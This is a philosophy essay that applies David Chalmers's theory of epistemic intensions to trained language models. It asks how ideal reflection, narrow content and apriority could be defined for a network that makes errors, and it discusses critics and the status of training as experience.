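# Epistemic intensions for trained networks: can ideal reflection be defined for a system that reasons imperfectly?

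## Epistemic intensions and the question a trained network raises

The epistemic intension of a thought is a function that assigns the thought a truth-value for each way the world might turn out to be. The value is true if the thought is right supposing things really are that way, and false if it is wrong. The philosopher David Chalmers has developed the notion since the 1990s as part of a theory of the contents of thoughts. He uses "thought" to mean a particular mental state of a particular thinker, such as a belief, an expectation or a hypothesis, that represents the world as being some way and can be true or false. The function's values depend on what someone could conclude from a complete description of the world in question, by ideal reasoning and without further experience, rather than on what the thinker would in fact say.

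Assuming ideal reflection seems harmless for people, because they notice and correct some of their mistakes, and we can imagine them continuing until none are left. A trained neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a harder case. It makes errors, its parameters stay fixed after training, and nothing in them distinguishes its errors from its considered opinions. We therefore have to define ideal reflection for a network before we can speak of its epistemic intensions.

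### Water at two scenarios

Intensions in general are older than epistemic intensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2010) introduces them as functions that give an expression's extension at every possible world. The extension of a name or description is the thing it picks out, and the extension of a sentence is its truth-value. "The greatest tennis player of all time" might pick out Roger Federer at one world and Rod Laver at another, where Federer went into banking.

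An epistemic intension takes a scenario as input. *The Components of Content* (Chalmers 2002) defines a scenario as a maximally specific way the world might be that nobody can rule out a priori. A claim is a priori, in Chalmers's sense, if ideal reflection could justify it conclusively without help from experience.

In 1975, Hilary Putnam published a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear, drinkable liquid in its oceans and lakes has a different chemical structure, abbreviated XYZ. Someone who knows no chemistry and wonders whether water is XYZ cannot refute the idea by reasoning alone, however long she tries.

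If she accepts that the liquid filling the oceans and lakes around her has always been H2O, she ought to deny that water is XYZ. The epistemic intension of her thought that water is XYZ is therefore false in that scenario. If she instead accepts that the liquid has always been XYZ, she ought to conclude that water is XYZ, so the intension is true in that scenario.

Readers who know Putnam or Saul Kripke may object that water is H2O in every possible world, so Twin Earth contains no water, only watery stuff. Chalmers accepts this when the XYZ-world is treated as a way things might have been, given that our oceans actually contain H2O. XYZ is then not water, if Kripke and Putnam are right. But the XYZ-world can also be treated as a hypothesis about how things actually are. "If the oceans turn out to contain XYZ, then water is XYZ" sounds right, while "if the oceans had contained XYZ, water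 would have been XYZ" does not, at least to Kripke. Epistemic intensions concern only the first kind of conditional.

A thinker can consider a scenario only under some description, and the wording matters. If the description of the XYZ-world included the sentence "the oceans contain no water", that sentence alone would settle the verdict. So Chalmers requires a canonical description, D for short, which states the scenario completely in vocabulary whose meaning does not shift between Earth and Twin Earth. This vocabulary excludes most names, words for natural kinds such as "water", and words that a speaker uses in deference to experts. It must include "I" and "now", because some worlds contain two planets, one with H2O and one with XYZ. Someone who knew every impersonal fact about such a world would still not know which planet she was on. A scenario therefore has a centre, which consists of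 a marked individual and a marked time.

D must also be complete, meaning that for every sentence S, ideal a priori reasoning rules out at least one of "D and S" and "D and not-S". For the definition, let S be a sentence that expresses the thought T, and let D be a canonical description of the scenario W.

- T's epistemic intension is true at W if "if D, then S" is a priori.
- It is false at W if "if D, then not-S" is a priori.
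- It is indeterminate at W if neither conditional is a priori, as may happen with vague words like "tall".

Chalmers's rule of thumb for finding the value is to ask, "If D is the case, is S the case?" The thinker supposes D, works out what it is rational to conclude, and gives a verdict.

Chalmers warns against evaluating a thought at a scenario by looking for a copy of it there and checking whether that copy is true. The thought that someone is thinking is false at a scenario that contains no thoughts, and therefore no copy of that thought. In the same way, the intension of a network's thought can take as input a scenario that contains no computers.

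### What the description contains

D is hopelessly large, but in 2001 Chalmers and Frank Jackson proposed which kinds of truth it would need for the actual world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* explains their proposal under the name PQTI. P is the complete microphysical truth, in the language of a finished physics. Q is the truth about what every subject's conscious experience is like. I contains the indexical truths about who the thinker is and what time it is. T is a "that's all" clause, which states that the world contains nothing beyond what the rest implies. Without T one could not derive that there are no ghosts, because a list of particles and experiences does not rule out things missing from the list.

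For the question about water, P specifies the molecular structure of the stuff in the oceans, Q specifies how it looks and tastes to people, and I specifies which oceans are around here. A good enough reasoner could infer "water is H2O" from these facts without any further observation.

The general claim behind the example is scrutability, the thesis that ideal reasoning from a limited class of base truths yields all truths. The class must be limited because S would follow trivially from a description that already contained S. In *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, a list of definitions for a later book, Chalmers requires a "compact" class, one that uses expressions from only a few families and avoids trivializing tricks. (His PQTI there also includes truths in the language of classical physics, about tables and planets as well as particles.) He also defines a generalized version of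 the thesis, which covers every scenario and not just the actual one. Intensions need this version because they must have values at Twin Earth too. PQTI may be insufficient for some scenarios, such as those with ghosts, where D would need more vocabulary. Chalmers treats the sufficiency of PQTI as a substantive claim separate from the definition of D, so a reader who doubts it can still accept the definition.

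A word's epistemic intension is the function that collects people's verdicts about what the word refers to in each scenario, and a definition may not match all of those verdicts. Defining "water" as "the clear, drinkable liquid in the oceans and lakes around here" gets most of them right, but Chalmers calls that phrase a first approximation and gives priority to the verdicts themselves. Kripke's case about the logician Kurt Gödel shows why. Suppose it turned out that a man called Gödel had stolen the proof of the incompleteness of arithmetic from a man called Schmidt. Anyone who defined Gödel as "whoever proved incompleteness" ought to conclude that Gödel was Schmidt. Hardly anyone does; people conclude that Gödel was a thief. The definition fails, but the people who reject it still give orderly verdicts about who Gödel is in each scenario.

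The Gödel case is the best-known argument against definitions of names, but it also gives Chalmers some support because it is evidence for a pattern of judgment. It does not prove that every name has a verdict at every scenario, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most pressing issue for the theory. Putting the function before any definition makes the theory easier to apply to networks, because a suitable pattern of verdicts would be enough and nobody would have to find a stored definition of water among the weights.

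The verdicts are ideal, however. On Chalmers's definition, a true theorem of mathematics has an intension that is true at every scenario, even if its proof is far too long for any human being, because what counts is whether a conclusive justification is possible. He writes elsewhere that what matters is "not whether a subject would actually judge that a belief is true", but whether a priori reasoning would in principle allow the subject to reach that judgment. The subject's mistakes and limits of memory and processing therefore don't affect the verdicts. To help readers imagine this, Chalmers suggests a thinker with a supercomputer at her side that stores the facts about W and does the calculations.

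### Oscar and Twin Oscar

Epistemic intensions are interesting largely because of a dispute about whether content is "in the head". Oscar lives on Earth, and Twin Oscar, who lives on Twin Earth, is his duplicate, a system with the same intrinsic properties. (Strictly, no inhabitant of Twin Earth could be an exact duplicate of Oscar, because a human body is full of H2O, but philosophers usually ignore this.) When Oscar thinks "water is wet", he thinks about H2O. When Twin Oscar thinks the thought he would express in the same words, he thinks about XYZ. Their thoughts are about different things, although nothing inside them differs. Philosophers call this sort of content wide.

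Narrow content is content that all duplicates share, whatever their surroundings or history. Epistemic intensions look like a good candidate. Suppose Oscar and Twin Oscar both wonder whether water is XYZ, and let *f* and *g* be the intensions of their respective thoughts. At the H2O-scenario, Oscar should say no. So should Twin Oscar, if he supposes that the liquid in *his* oceans has been H2O all along. At the XYZ-scenario, both should say yes. The same goes for the other scenarios, so *f* = *g*. Oscar's thought is nevertheless false and Twin Oscar's true, because the two men live in different scenarios and the shared function gives a different value at each. Chalmers holds that duplicates always share epistemic intensions, arguing that whatever a thinker could justify a priori, a duplicate could justify too.

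The duplicates that philosophers imagine for people have a real counterpart in trained networks, which are routinely copied. A company that serves a language model to the public may run thousands of copies of one file at once, on different continents.

### How a network produces a verdict

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Software first splits the input text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and replaces each token with an identifying number. The network turns those numbers into vectors (lists of numbers) and puts them through a long sequence of arithmetical operations, in which most of the multiplication is by weights. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. The network outputs, for every token in the vocabulary,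 the probability that it comes next.

In training, a program compares these predictions with the token that actually comes next in a text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Further rounds of training may use human feedback on answers. After that, the weights stay fixed.

To produce text, the software picks one token, adds it to the input and starts another forward pass. This is called sampling, and it usually involves chance. If the network gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*τ*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*τ*) over all tokens *j*. An engineer sets *τ*, the temperature. Near zero, the software almost always picks the top-scoring token, and at higher settings unlikely tokens become more probable. A forward pass can take in only a limited number of tokens, called the context window, and text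 outside it has no influence on the output.

The weights, architecture and running code together determine the probabilities. Two copies given the same input therefore produce the same probabilities, but they may produce different text because the text is sampled from those probabilities.

A researcher can put a conditional question to such a system in a prompt. She describes a world in which the liquid that falls as rain, fills the lakes and comes out of the taps is, and always has been, a compound called XYZ. She asks the model to suppose that this is how things actually are, and then to say whether, if so, water is XYZ, yes or no. She can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token and take the more probable one as the verdict, or she can let the model write out some reasoning first and see what answer it reaches.

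The network's output falls some way short of an epistemic intension. If "yes" gets a probability of 0.9 and "no" gets 0.1, about one sampled answer in ten will be "no" with the same weights, and it is the researcher who adds the rule that the more probable answer counts as the verdict. Different wording may also shift the probabilities. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, grants that on many issues current systems give no stable verdict, or one that varies with the prompt, and he compares them to people who are in between believing something and not believing it. The prompt also contained only a few sentences about rain and taps, because D is too long for any context window.

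Suppose, though, that a model firmly and repeatedly answers "no" to the XYZ question. Perhaps it has the ordinary concept of water and has made a mistake. Its training text may well have included much philosophy in which XYZ is *not* water, and it may have answered the question about how things might have been instead of the one about how things are. Or perhaps it has an unusual concept, one that applies only to H2O however the world turns out to be, and has reasoned with it correctly. These two descriptions assign different epistemic intensions but fit the same weights and outputs. With a person, we could talk it over and see which answer she stood by. We can also continue the conversation with a model, but that gives us more output from the same weights, and someone still has to decide which part of it counts as reflection and which as further error.

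### Thoughts, and two questions about any proposal

Asking about a network's epistemic intensions assumes that some of its states are thoughts. Chalmers accepts this in a deliberately undemanding sense. He holds that networks have "generalized propositional attitudes", states that represent the world truly or falsely without requiring a mind, with the active ones in the activations and the standing ones in the weights. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that networks have thoughts about water or anything else beyond text. They argue that words mean something only when they are produced with the right intentions, and that a system that learns only to predict tokens could at most have beliefs about tokens. If they are right, the model in the last example has no thought about water that could have an intension, so the dispute over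 its "no" is empty.

We can grant the assumption. The weights, together with the architecture and the code, determine what a network does with any input, including its errors. A proposal about what the network would conclude on ideal reflection needs some basis for distinguishing those conclusions from the network's actual outputs, so we should ask which facts the proposal uses besides the weights. These might include the text the network was trained on, the truths of arithmetic, standards of good reasoning, or the interests of whoever is interpreting the outputs.

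The second question is whether those facts could differ between duplicates. If so, two identical networks could differ in content, and the content is not narrow. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give an example, although they use it to deny that models respond to the intelligibility of text as opposed to its statistics. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the syntax of English but very different meanings. If everything else about the training data stayed the same, a network trained on English* would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. In this version of Twin Earth, any proposal that relies on what the words in the training text meant will assign the two duplicates different contents.

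Narrow content need only be the same wherever the weights are the same, so all of a network's duplicates can share a content that nobody could work out from their weights alone. Suppose a network has the thought that 389 times 47 is 18,283, but outputs that this is false when the question comes up. The equation is correct, so on Chalmers's definition the thought's intension is true at every scenario, for this network and for each of its duplicates. An engineer who examined the weights would find a disposition to say "false". To work out the intension, she would also need to know some arithmetic, which is a fact beyond the weights, even though it cannot vary between copies.

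We may also be unable to discover a content even when the system alone determines it. Whether a program halts on a given input depends only on the program and the input, so the answer is the same for every copy. Yet no algorithm gives the right answer for all programs (the halting problem). Chalmers mentions this as a possible limit on what anyone can learn about an AI system's attitudes, if some of them depend on whether a process halts. A proposal that identifies a network's ideal verdict with the answer its outputs would eventually settle on could well run into that limit.

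## Chalmers's definition: what could be justified a priori

Chalmers counts a thought as a priori when it can be "conclusively non-experientially justified on ideal rational reflection". His fullest statement of this definition is in Chalmers (2004), which appeared in print as *The foundations of two-dimensional semantics* (2006). The definition of an intension uses "a priori" in this sense. A thought is a priori if such a justification is possible, even if the system that has the thought will never find it. This does not depend on the answer that anyone's outputs would settle on.

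### Five stipulations

For Chalmers, apriority belongs to particular thoughts, and to sentences only through the thoughts they express. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used "Neptune" as a name for whatever was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, so he could know without looking that Neptune, if it exists, disturbs the orbit of Uranus. Chalmers imagines that Le Verrier's wife picked up the name without that association. She can utter the same sentence, but no amount of reflection will justify the thought she expresses with it. A language model produces the same sentence in many contexts, so the sentence could well express an a priori thought after one prompt and an empirical thought after another.

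Whether a thought is a priori also depends on how it presents the thing it is about (its "mode of presentation"). "Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are Venus. Some philosophers, including Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames, conclude that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is a priori because it means only that Venus is Venus. Chalmers disagrees because justifying the thought that people express with this sentence takes astronomical evidence, even though a different thought about the same planet may not.

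The idealization is the one already described, which sets aside the thinker's mistakes and limits.

Introspection is excluded along with perception. Many philosophers would say that I know a priori that I am thinking, but Chalmers counts introspection as a kind of experience, so on his definition I don't. For a network, this means that nothing it might learn by monitoring its activations or rereading its own output is a priori. (Whether its training also counts as experience is a separate problem.)

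Finally, the justification must be conclusive, as a proof is. Computers have checked that every even number from 4 up to a very large bound is the sum of two primes. Each instance is a priori, and together they make the generalization very credible. But they don't make it a priori in Chalmers's sense, as a proof would, because there could still be an exception beyond the bound. A high probability from a network isn't conclusive justification either, since a model may give "true" a probability of 0.99 because similar sentences were true in its training text. If a model reaches a theorem by a bad argument, however, the thought is still a priori, because someone could justify it properly.

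Chalmers makes apriority sensitive to particular thoughts and to modes of presentation because he wants it to track what is rationally significant for a thinker. He adds the other conditions because he wants an a priori thought to be true under every coherent hypothesis about the actual world. Inductive and introspective knowledge fail that test, because there are scenarios in which the sun has risen every day so far but does not rise tomorrow, and scenarios in which I am not thinking. He presents the definition as a stipulation, and lets anyone who dislikes this use of "a priori" say "epistemically necessary" instead.

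### A proof too long for any possible being

Chalmers takes the idealized notion of apriority as primitive, which means that his theory uses it without defining it in other terms. He does write that what matters is whether it is possible that the corresponding thought be justified a priori, but he warns in a note that this is an intuitive description and not a definition. His warning counts against reading the idealization as a claim about a possible being, on which a thought that the network cannot justify is a priori because something cleverer could justify it.

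Chalmers argues from a hypothetical case in which some deep necessity prevents any being from constructing a proof of more than a million steps. Nobody could justify a statement whose proof needs more steps than that, so it would fail the supposed definition, but he holds that it would still be epistemically necessary.

Putting numbers into the case shows why he has to hold this. Let S be a theorem whose shortest proof takes 1.2 million steps, and let L be a lemma that the proof reaches halfway. Suppose one possible being could prove L and another could prove "if L, then S", each in about 600,000 steps, but nobody could live long enough to write out the full proof of S. If apriority required a possible prover, L and "if L, then S" would be a priori, but S would not. When a thought is not a priori, there should be some scenario at which it is false. At that scenario, L and "if L, then S" would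 be true and S would be false, so a contradiction would count as a coherent way for the world to be. Taking the notion as primitive avoids this.

The drawback is that the definition does not describe a bigger network, a longer computation or a better training run whose answers we could look up, even in imagination. It relies on the weights and also on facts about which thoughts could be conclusively justified. For Chalmers, ideal reflection consists in the same thing for a particular network as for every other thinker, and we already have some understanding of it from proof and analysis. This seems reasonable for arithmetic, but it helps much less in determining which concept the network has.

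### Do copies share an intension?

Chalmers argues from two premises that epistemic content is narrow. The first is that apriority is narrow. If I could justify a thought a priori, my duplicate could justify the corresponding thought by corresponding reasoning. The second is that considering a scenario is narrow. If I think that scenario W is actual, my duplicate's corresponding thought is also that W is actual. This second premise depends on the canonical description D, which contains no words whose meaning could differ between us.

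Let T be my thought and T′ my duplicate's, and suppose that T's intension is true at W. Then "if D, then T" is a priori for me. My duplicate's corresponding conditional is "if D, then T′", with the same D, because considering a scenario is narrow. Apriority is also narrow, so this conditional is a priori for my duplicate, and the intension of T′ is true at W. The same reasoning works for falsity, and if we start from T′ instead of T, so the two intensions agree everywhere.

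Chalmers states the conclusion for physical and phenomenal duplicates, which are alike in their physical make-up and experience. Two copies of a network on different chips need not be physically alike, so to apply the argument to them we have to assume that a network's thoughts depend only on its computation, not on the hardware. We also have to give both copies the same input, because Chalmers's thoughts are passing states, more like an entertained idea than a stored opinion, and copies with the same weights but different prompts have different activations. With the same prompt and the same random numbers for sampling, every activation in one copy has an exact counterpart in the other. "The corresponding thought" then means the state at the same place in the same computation.

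Two such copies, one in Ireland and one in Virginia, might each have a thought that it would express as "I am in Europe". Both thoughts have the same intension, which is true at scenarios whose marked individual is in Europe and false at the others. The copy in Ireland is right and the copy in Virginia is wrong only because they are at the centres of different scenarios.

A harder test uses the two training languages from earlier, English and English*, which produce networks with identical weights. Suppose "bachelor" means lawyer in English*, and both networks output "all bachelors are unmarried". The network trained on English seems to have an a priori thought, while the one trained on English* seems to think that all lawyers are unmarried, which no reflection could justify. If so, apriority is not narrow and the argument fails.

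Chalmers discusses a similar pair of people, each of whom partly understands the word and relies on the community for its meaning. He replies that neither of their thoughts is a priori, because someone who uses a word to mean whatever others mean by it needs experience to find out what they mean. If the two networks defer to the community this way about "bachelor", their thoughts have the same intension, which is true, roughly, wherever the community's word "bachelor" applies only to unmarried people. If the networks do not defer, their concepts depend on their own dispositions, which are identical, so the intensions match in this case too.

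The reply works unless the training text fixes what a network means even when the network does not defer to anyone. Some philosophers will think that it does, since history is the most obvious reason to say that either copy means anything by "bachelor". They should reject the premise that apriority is narrow. Chalmers supports that premise by arguing that each justification can plausibly be matched with a counterpart, but the matching assumes that the two thoughts already stand in the same rational relations.

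### Narrow, but not explained by the weights

Even if the premises hold, it does not follow that a network's intensions are in its weights. Chalmers does not discuss this point for networks, so what follows is an analysis of his definition.

On Chalmers's definition, the content of a network's thought depends on everything that duplicates share (*w*) and on the facts about which thoughts conclusive reasoning could justify (*R*). The arithmetic that the engineer needed in the multiplication example belongs to *R*. If the facts in *R* are necessary, they are the same in every possible situation that contains the network, so two duplicates with the same *w* must have thoughts with the same content. The content is then narrow, even though *w* alone does not explain it.

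This makes narrowness fairly easy to achieve. Suppose we add up all the digits in the file that stores a network's weights, and assign the network the digit of pi at that position. Every copy of the file gets the same digit, wherever it is and whatever its history, but nobody would call that digit the content of anything. A proof that epistemic intensions are narrow therefore rules out one kind of dependence on the surroundings, but gives no reason to think that the network itself distinguishes its mistakes from its considered views.

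The argument also depends on its "if", which someone might reject by holding that good reasoning is whatever a community of reasoners endorses. *R* would then vary between communities, and two copies of a network in different communities could differ in content. Chalmers must deny that conclusive a priori justification varies in this way. Most people would agree with him about multiplication, but he is less obviously right when the verdict concerns what to call a strange liquid.

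### The same thought in a better reasoner

There is also a problem with *w*. The definition says that the network's thought is a priori if *that thought* can be justified. The network as it stands may be unable to justify it, so we consider a justification that the network could not produce. We then need to say what makes the thought at the end of that justification the same thought that the network had. When Chalmers explains what it is for a description to settle a sentence, he explicitly requires that the sentence express the same thought in the relevant conditional as it originally did.

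This was easy for duplicates because we could match states by their place in the computation. But an ideal reasoner performs a different computation from the network's, and we introduced it because it reaches different answers.

The definition needs a criterion for when an ideal reasoner's thought counts as the same as the network's. Sharing words is not enough, because Le Verrier and his wife use the same words for different thoughts. Sharing a subject matter is not enough either, because thoughts about Hesperus and thoughts about Phosphorus are different thoughts about the same planet, Venus. Requiring the same epistemic intension would be circular, because that intension is what we are trying to find. The remaining candidate is the thought's role in the thinker's reasoning, and Chalmers says that a thought's epistemic properties are tied to its inferential role. But the role of the network's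 thought includes errors that the ideal reasoner doesn't make, so the criterion must specify which parts of the role stay the same when those errors are corrected.

Two flawless reasoners could disagree about the XYZ question, to which the model firmly answers "no". Anna has the ordinary concept of water and answers "yes". Bea has a concept that applies only to H2O however things turn out, so she answers "no". Neither makes a mistake, so more logic, memory or time would not change their answers. Chalmers's definition gives the right intension for each of their thoughts, but it does not determine which of them has the network's concept.

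I suspect we overlook this with people because a person keeps her thought in mind as she reflects on it. When she works through it with a pencil, finds a slip and says "so *that's* wrong", we assume she has changed her mind about the thought she started with. This still relies on a judgment that the thought is the same, but people make that judgment easily and mostly agree on it. We have less to base it on with a network whose weights are fixed.

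Chalmers can fairly say that his definition was never meant to solve this problem. He describes the epistemic necessity of thoughts as the true conceptual primitive of his approach, so the definition takes the thoughts as given. But the worry about networks was partly about which thoughts they have. The answer also affects narrowness. Copies of a network must share the same thought if the weights and the running computation determine whether that thought is Anna's or Bea's, but their thoughts may differ if the meanings of the training text determine this.

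### A system that is told it is unreliable

Readers who distrust the idea of the a priori can instead use what Chalmers calls a Ramsey intension, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It is true at W if a subject who hypothetically accepted D should rationally conclude that T. This definition needs only a notion of rational inference, and it is closer to what a researcher does when she prompts a model with a conditional question.

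The alternative runs into trouble when D contains bad news about the reasoner. Chalmers (2012), in *Insulated Idealization and the Problem of Self-Doubt*, an excursus in his book *Constructing the World*, tells the story of John, who may have taken a drug that makes people incompetent at arithmetic. Let M be "57 + 65 = 122" and let U be "my judgments about M have at most a 50 percent chance of being correct". If John learned U, he ought to lose confidence in M. So his rational credence in M on the supposition of U (his degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) should be at most one half:

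cr(M | U) ≤ 0.5

Now suppose John really has taken the drug. A complete description of his world implies U, and it seems to contain nothing that would restore his confidence. His credence in M given that description should then also be at most 0.5. But M is true. So he can't work out M from a complete description, which contradicts the thesis that such a description yields all truths.

Chalmers thinks even an ideally rational John should not be certain that 57 + 65 is 122 (M) while accepting that his judgment about M is no better than a coin toss. That would sound much like saying "it is raining and I don't believe it is raining". John can't solve the problem by introspecting that he is reasoning well, because if he supposes that he reasons badly, his introspection is no longer good evidence. Adding M to the description would make M justifiable again, but the drug could have affected all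 of his reasoning, and adding every truth would make the thesis trivial.

The problem also affects logic, as the philosopher David Christensen pointed out in 2007. Even an ideal reasoner would not be certain of anything, because nobody can be certain that they haven't been given a drug that ruins their logic. If my credence that I have been given the drug is 0.01, and my credence in some logical truth would be 0.5 in that case, my overall credence in that truth cannot exceed 0.99 + 0.005, or 0.995.

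To deal with this, Chalmers separates two kinds of rational principle. Ordinary principles take a thinker from premises about arithmetic to conclusions about arithmetic. "Level-crossing" principles let her beliefs about her own abilities restrain those conclusions. He then imagines a reasoner called Achilles who can enter an insulated mode, which switches off the level-crossing principles. In this mode, Achilles carries on doing arithmetic even if he believes he is hopeless at it.

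In the insulated mode, Achilles must also be unable to introspect or perceive. Suppose he believes he has taken a pill that makes all his mathematical beliefs false. If he could observe that he believes Fermat's Last Theorem, he would infer by ordinary logic that the theorem is false. Under these conditions, and as long as his other reasoning is good, he reaches at least as many truths as a fully rational thinker, and sometimes more, because misleading evidence that he is unreliable can't stop him.

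Achilles is only a device, since Chalmers doubts that there could be a truly ideal thinker, as opposed to a series of better and better ones. He prefers to speak of what one ought to believe once the level-crossing principles are set aside, or of the warrants that exist for a belief. A proof of M is an insulated warrant for M, and it exists whether or not John can use it. If cr* denotes insulated rational credence, cr*(M | U) can be high even though cr(M | U) is not.

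This case is realistic for a network. Suppose a model gets half of its three-digit multiplications wrong. Any complete description D of its *actual* circumstances implies this error rate, since D covers everything that happens in the computer. Without insulation, a reasoner in the model's position who accepted D should have a credence of about one half that 389 times 47 is 18,283. The Ramsey intension of the model's thought would then be indeterminate there, even though the thought is true. One of the core theses in Chalmers's *Scott Soames' Two-Dimensionalism* (2006) implies that a sentence's intension, evaluated at the speaker's own scenario, gives its actual truth-value. Uninsulated Ramsey intensions would violate this in exactly the subjects where a network makes many mistakes.

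With insulation the value is "true", as it should be. The definition in terms of apriority gets the same result more directly. If an equation is a priori, then so is "if D, then the equation holds", whatever D includes about the competence of the system at the centre. Chalmers allows that self-doubt might, at most, prevent a subject from becoming certain of the conditional, but he can answer that by requiring only that a conclusive insulated warrant exists. The pill case also looks different on this definition. A description on which all of a network's arithmetical outputs are false, and one of them is "389 times 47 is 18,283", does not describe a scenario, because arithmetic rules it out.

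Insulation does not turn a network's outputs into ideal verdicts, however. If the sentence "you are unreliable at arithmetic" had no effect on the model, the model would still make the same multiplication errors. Achilles does well because the rest of his reasoning is already good. Insulation excludes one influence on the answer, and we still need an account of the reasoning that remains. Insulation does give researchers a reason to be cautious about prompts. If a warning about unreliability lowers the probability of "true" from 0.9 to 0.6, that is no evidence that the intension has changed, because the model may be responding much as a sensible person would.

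### Speaks and Schroeter

Speaks (2009), in *Epistemic two-dimensionalism*, objects that Chalmers's definition is circular as an explanation of apriority. Two-dimensionalists like Chalmers hold that a sentence is a priori if and only if its epistemic intension is true at every scenario. An intension is true at a scenario when the scenario's description epistemically necessitates the sentence, and Speaks argues that this must be equivalent to the conditional from the description to the sentence being a priori. Explaining apriority through intensions therefore requires an account of a priori entailment, which could explain apriority without them.

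Chalmers had already conceded much of this in 2004, when he wrote that the connection between meaning and reason is "built in to a large extent by definition". He denied that this made the analysis trivial, because the value of the notion lies in what it helps to explain, such as why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is informative or what Oscar and Twin Oscar have in common. In his comments on Soames, he says that the debate should centre on the substantive question of whether some relatively limited vocabulary is enough to settle all truths, and no definition guarantees that it is.

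I think Speaks is right about explanation and Chalmers's reply is adequate for his own purposes. Someone who already understands ideal reasoning can use it to define content. But for a network, we need to understand ideal reasoning itself, and a definition of content that presupposes it can't help with that.

Speaks also argues that the definition counts some sentences as a priori when they are not. Suppose he associates two equally important clusters of properties, F and G, with the name "Mick Jagger". In a scenario where one man has all of F and a different man has all of G, nothing favours either man, so the name picks out nobody and "Mick Jagger exists" is presumably false. Then "if Mick Jagger exists, then F and G do not belong to two different men" is true in every scenario, and therefore a priori by the definition. But surely nobody can deduce from Jagger's existence that F and G do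 not belong to two different men.

Much depends on the word "presumably" here. A defender of Chalmers can say that when there is a tie, "Mick Jagger exists" is indeterminate, not false. The conditional is then not true at that scenario, so the theory no longer implies that it is a priori. This also seems to me the better description of a tie. Training text often mixes up people who share a name, so networks will probably have many such cases, and their intensions may have large indeterminate regions.

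Chalmers tries to make his framework usable by philosophers who don't accept controversial doctrines about reason and possibility. In *The rationalist foundations of Chalmers's 2-d semantics*, Schroeter (2004) argues that the framework's canonical descriptions still depend on those doctrines, because they require a language in which thinkers have accurate a priori access to the space of possibilities. Anyone who doubts that reason has such access will doubt that such a language can exist, or that we could recognize it if it did.

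One of her worries concerns intrinsic properties. We know from physics what mass does, but perhaps not what it is in itself, and there may be no neutral way to think about that hidden nature. Two possible worlds could then differ in their hidden natures and still fit the same neutral description. Chalmers replies that this would not be a problem for epistemic intensions. Several worlds would correspond to a single scenario because, by hypothesis, no thinker could tell them apart. This would disrupt the neat match between what is conceivable and what is metaphysically possible, but he is prepared to weaken that match.

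His more general reply is to construct scenarios from sentences rather than possible worlds. He can identify a scenario with a class of equivalent sentences, each consistent a priori and detailed enough to leave no question open. Chalmers notes in his comments on Soames that canonical descriptions then no longer have to use only neutral vocabulary.

This answers the part of Schroeter's charge that concerns access to metaphysical possibility, but some of the charge still applies. The sentences belong to an idealized language with infinitely long conjunctions and a term for every concept of the relevant kind. Its terms must be invariant, meaning that two people who use the same sentence with full competence can never differ over whether it is a priori. We have no independent test for invariance. The difficulty is greater for a network, because D includes words for what conscious experience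 is like, and the definition asks whether a possible thought *of the subject's* that D is the case would imply T. A network that has never had an experience may use "the look of red" only for whatever people mean by it. To think D without deferring to other people's meaning, it would need concepts that it perhaps cannot have, and we would have to decide whether a system with those concepts could still be thinking the network's thoughts.

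## Moving what was learned in training into the premises

A priori justification cannot rest on experience, but nearly everything a language model does with its input comes from its training text. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is noise. If we set aside everything that training contributed, the network would have no thoughts to justify. So we have to decide how a theory of justification should classify training.

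Suppose we treat training as experience. A model that has processed a million pages about France is then like someone who has read widely about the country but never been there. Its confidence that Paris is the capital rests on testimony, so the thought is empirical. The model also learned multiplication from text, but that doesn't make multiplication empirical. Children learn their tables from teachers and books, and philosophers usually say that this experience supplies the concepts, while a proof can supply the justification.

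Suppose instead that we treat training like natural selection, which shaped human brains but isn't part of any living person's experience. A model's experience would then begin with the prompt, and its tendency to complete "the capital of France is" with "Paris" would be innate. The thought that Paris is the capital still wouldn't be a priori in Chalmers's sense, because an innate belief can be false, and there are coherent scenarios in which the capital is Lyon.

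The choice makes little difference for plain facts like this one. It matters when a connection could be either information about a thing or part of the concept of it. Take the model that answers "no" to the XYZ question. If training is experience, the model has read that water is H2O and should suspend that belief while it considers the XYZ-scenario. Its "no" is then a mistake, and it has Anna's ordinary concept of water. If training is an endowment, the link between "water" and H2O may be part of what lets the model think about water at all. If so, its "no" is correct, and it has Bea's concept, which applies only to H2O. So for the same weights, "if D, then water is XYZ" is a priori if training is experience, and "if D, then water is not XYZ" may be a priori if training is an endowment.

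### The cosmoscope and the frontloading argument

Chalmers has an argument that, if it succeeds, makes this choice unnecessary by removing experience from the justification of such conditionals. It starts from conditional scrutability, which is weaker than a priori scrutability. According to Garrett's (2013) review of *Constructing the World*, S is *conditionally* scrutable from C for a thinker if she is in a position to know that if C, then S, and *a priori* scrutable if she is in a position to know this conditional a priori. A chemist who hears what the molecules in a lake are like can conclude that the lake contains water, but she may be relying on everything she has ever learned.

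To support the conditional version, Chalmers imagines a cosmoscope, a machine that makes all the information in PQTI usable. Donaldson (2014), reviewing *Constructing the World*, lists its parts. A supercomputer stores the information and does the calculations, and a display zooms in on the matter in any region. A virtual reality device gives the user any conscious experience that PQTI describes, a marker shows where she is, and simulations show what would have happened in other circumstances. With it, she could find out who Jack the Ripper was, or whether there is life on other planets.

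deRosset (2015), in *Review of David Chalmers's Constructing the World*, explains how she might settle a scientific question. If she doesn't know what temperature is, she can find the scientists who discovered that it is the average kinetic energy of molecules, look over their shoulders, and follow their reasoning or have the machine check it. Anything that anyone has found out, she could find out in the same way. Garrett complains that once we replace the technical terms with their definitions, the argument's first premise is hard to tell from its conclusion. That seems right about the argument as Chalmers sets it out, but the machine's real job is to make the premise believable, and deRosset, who is critical of what comes next, grants that it does.

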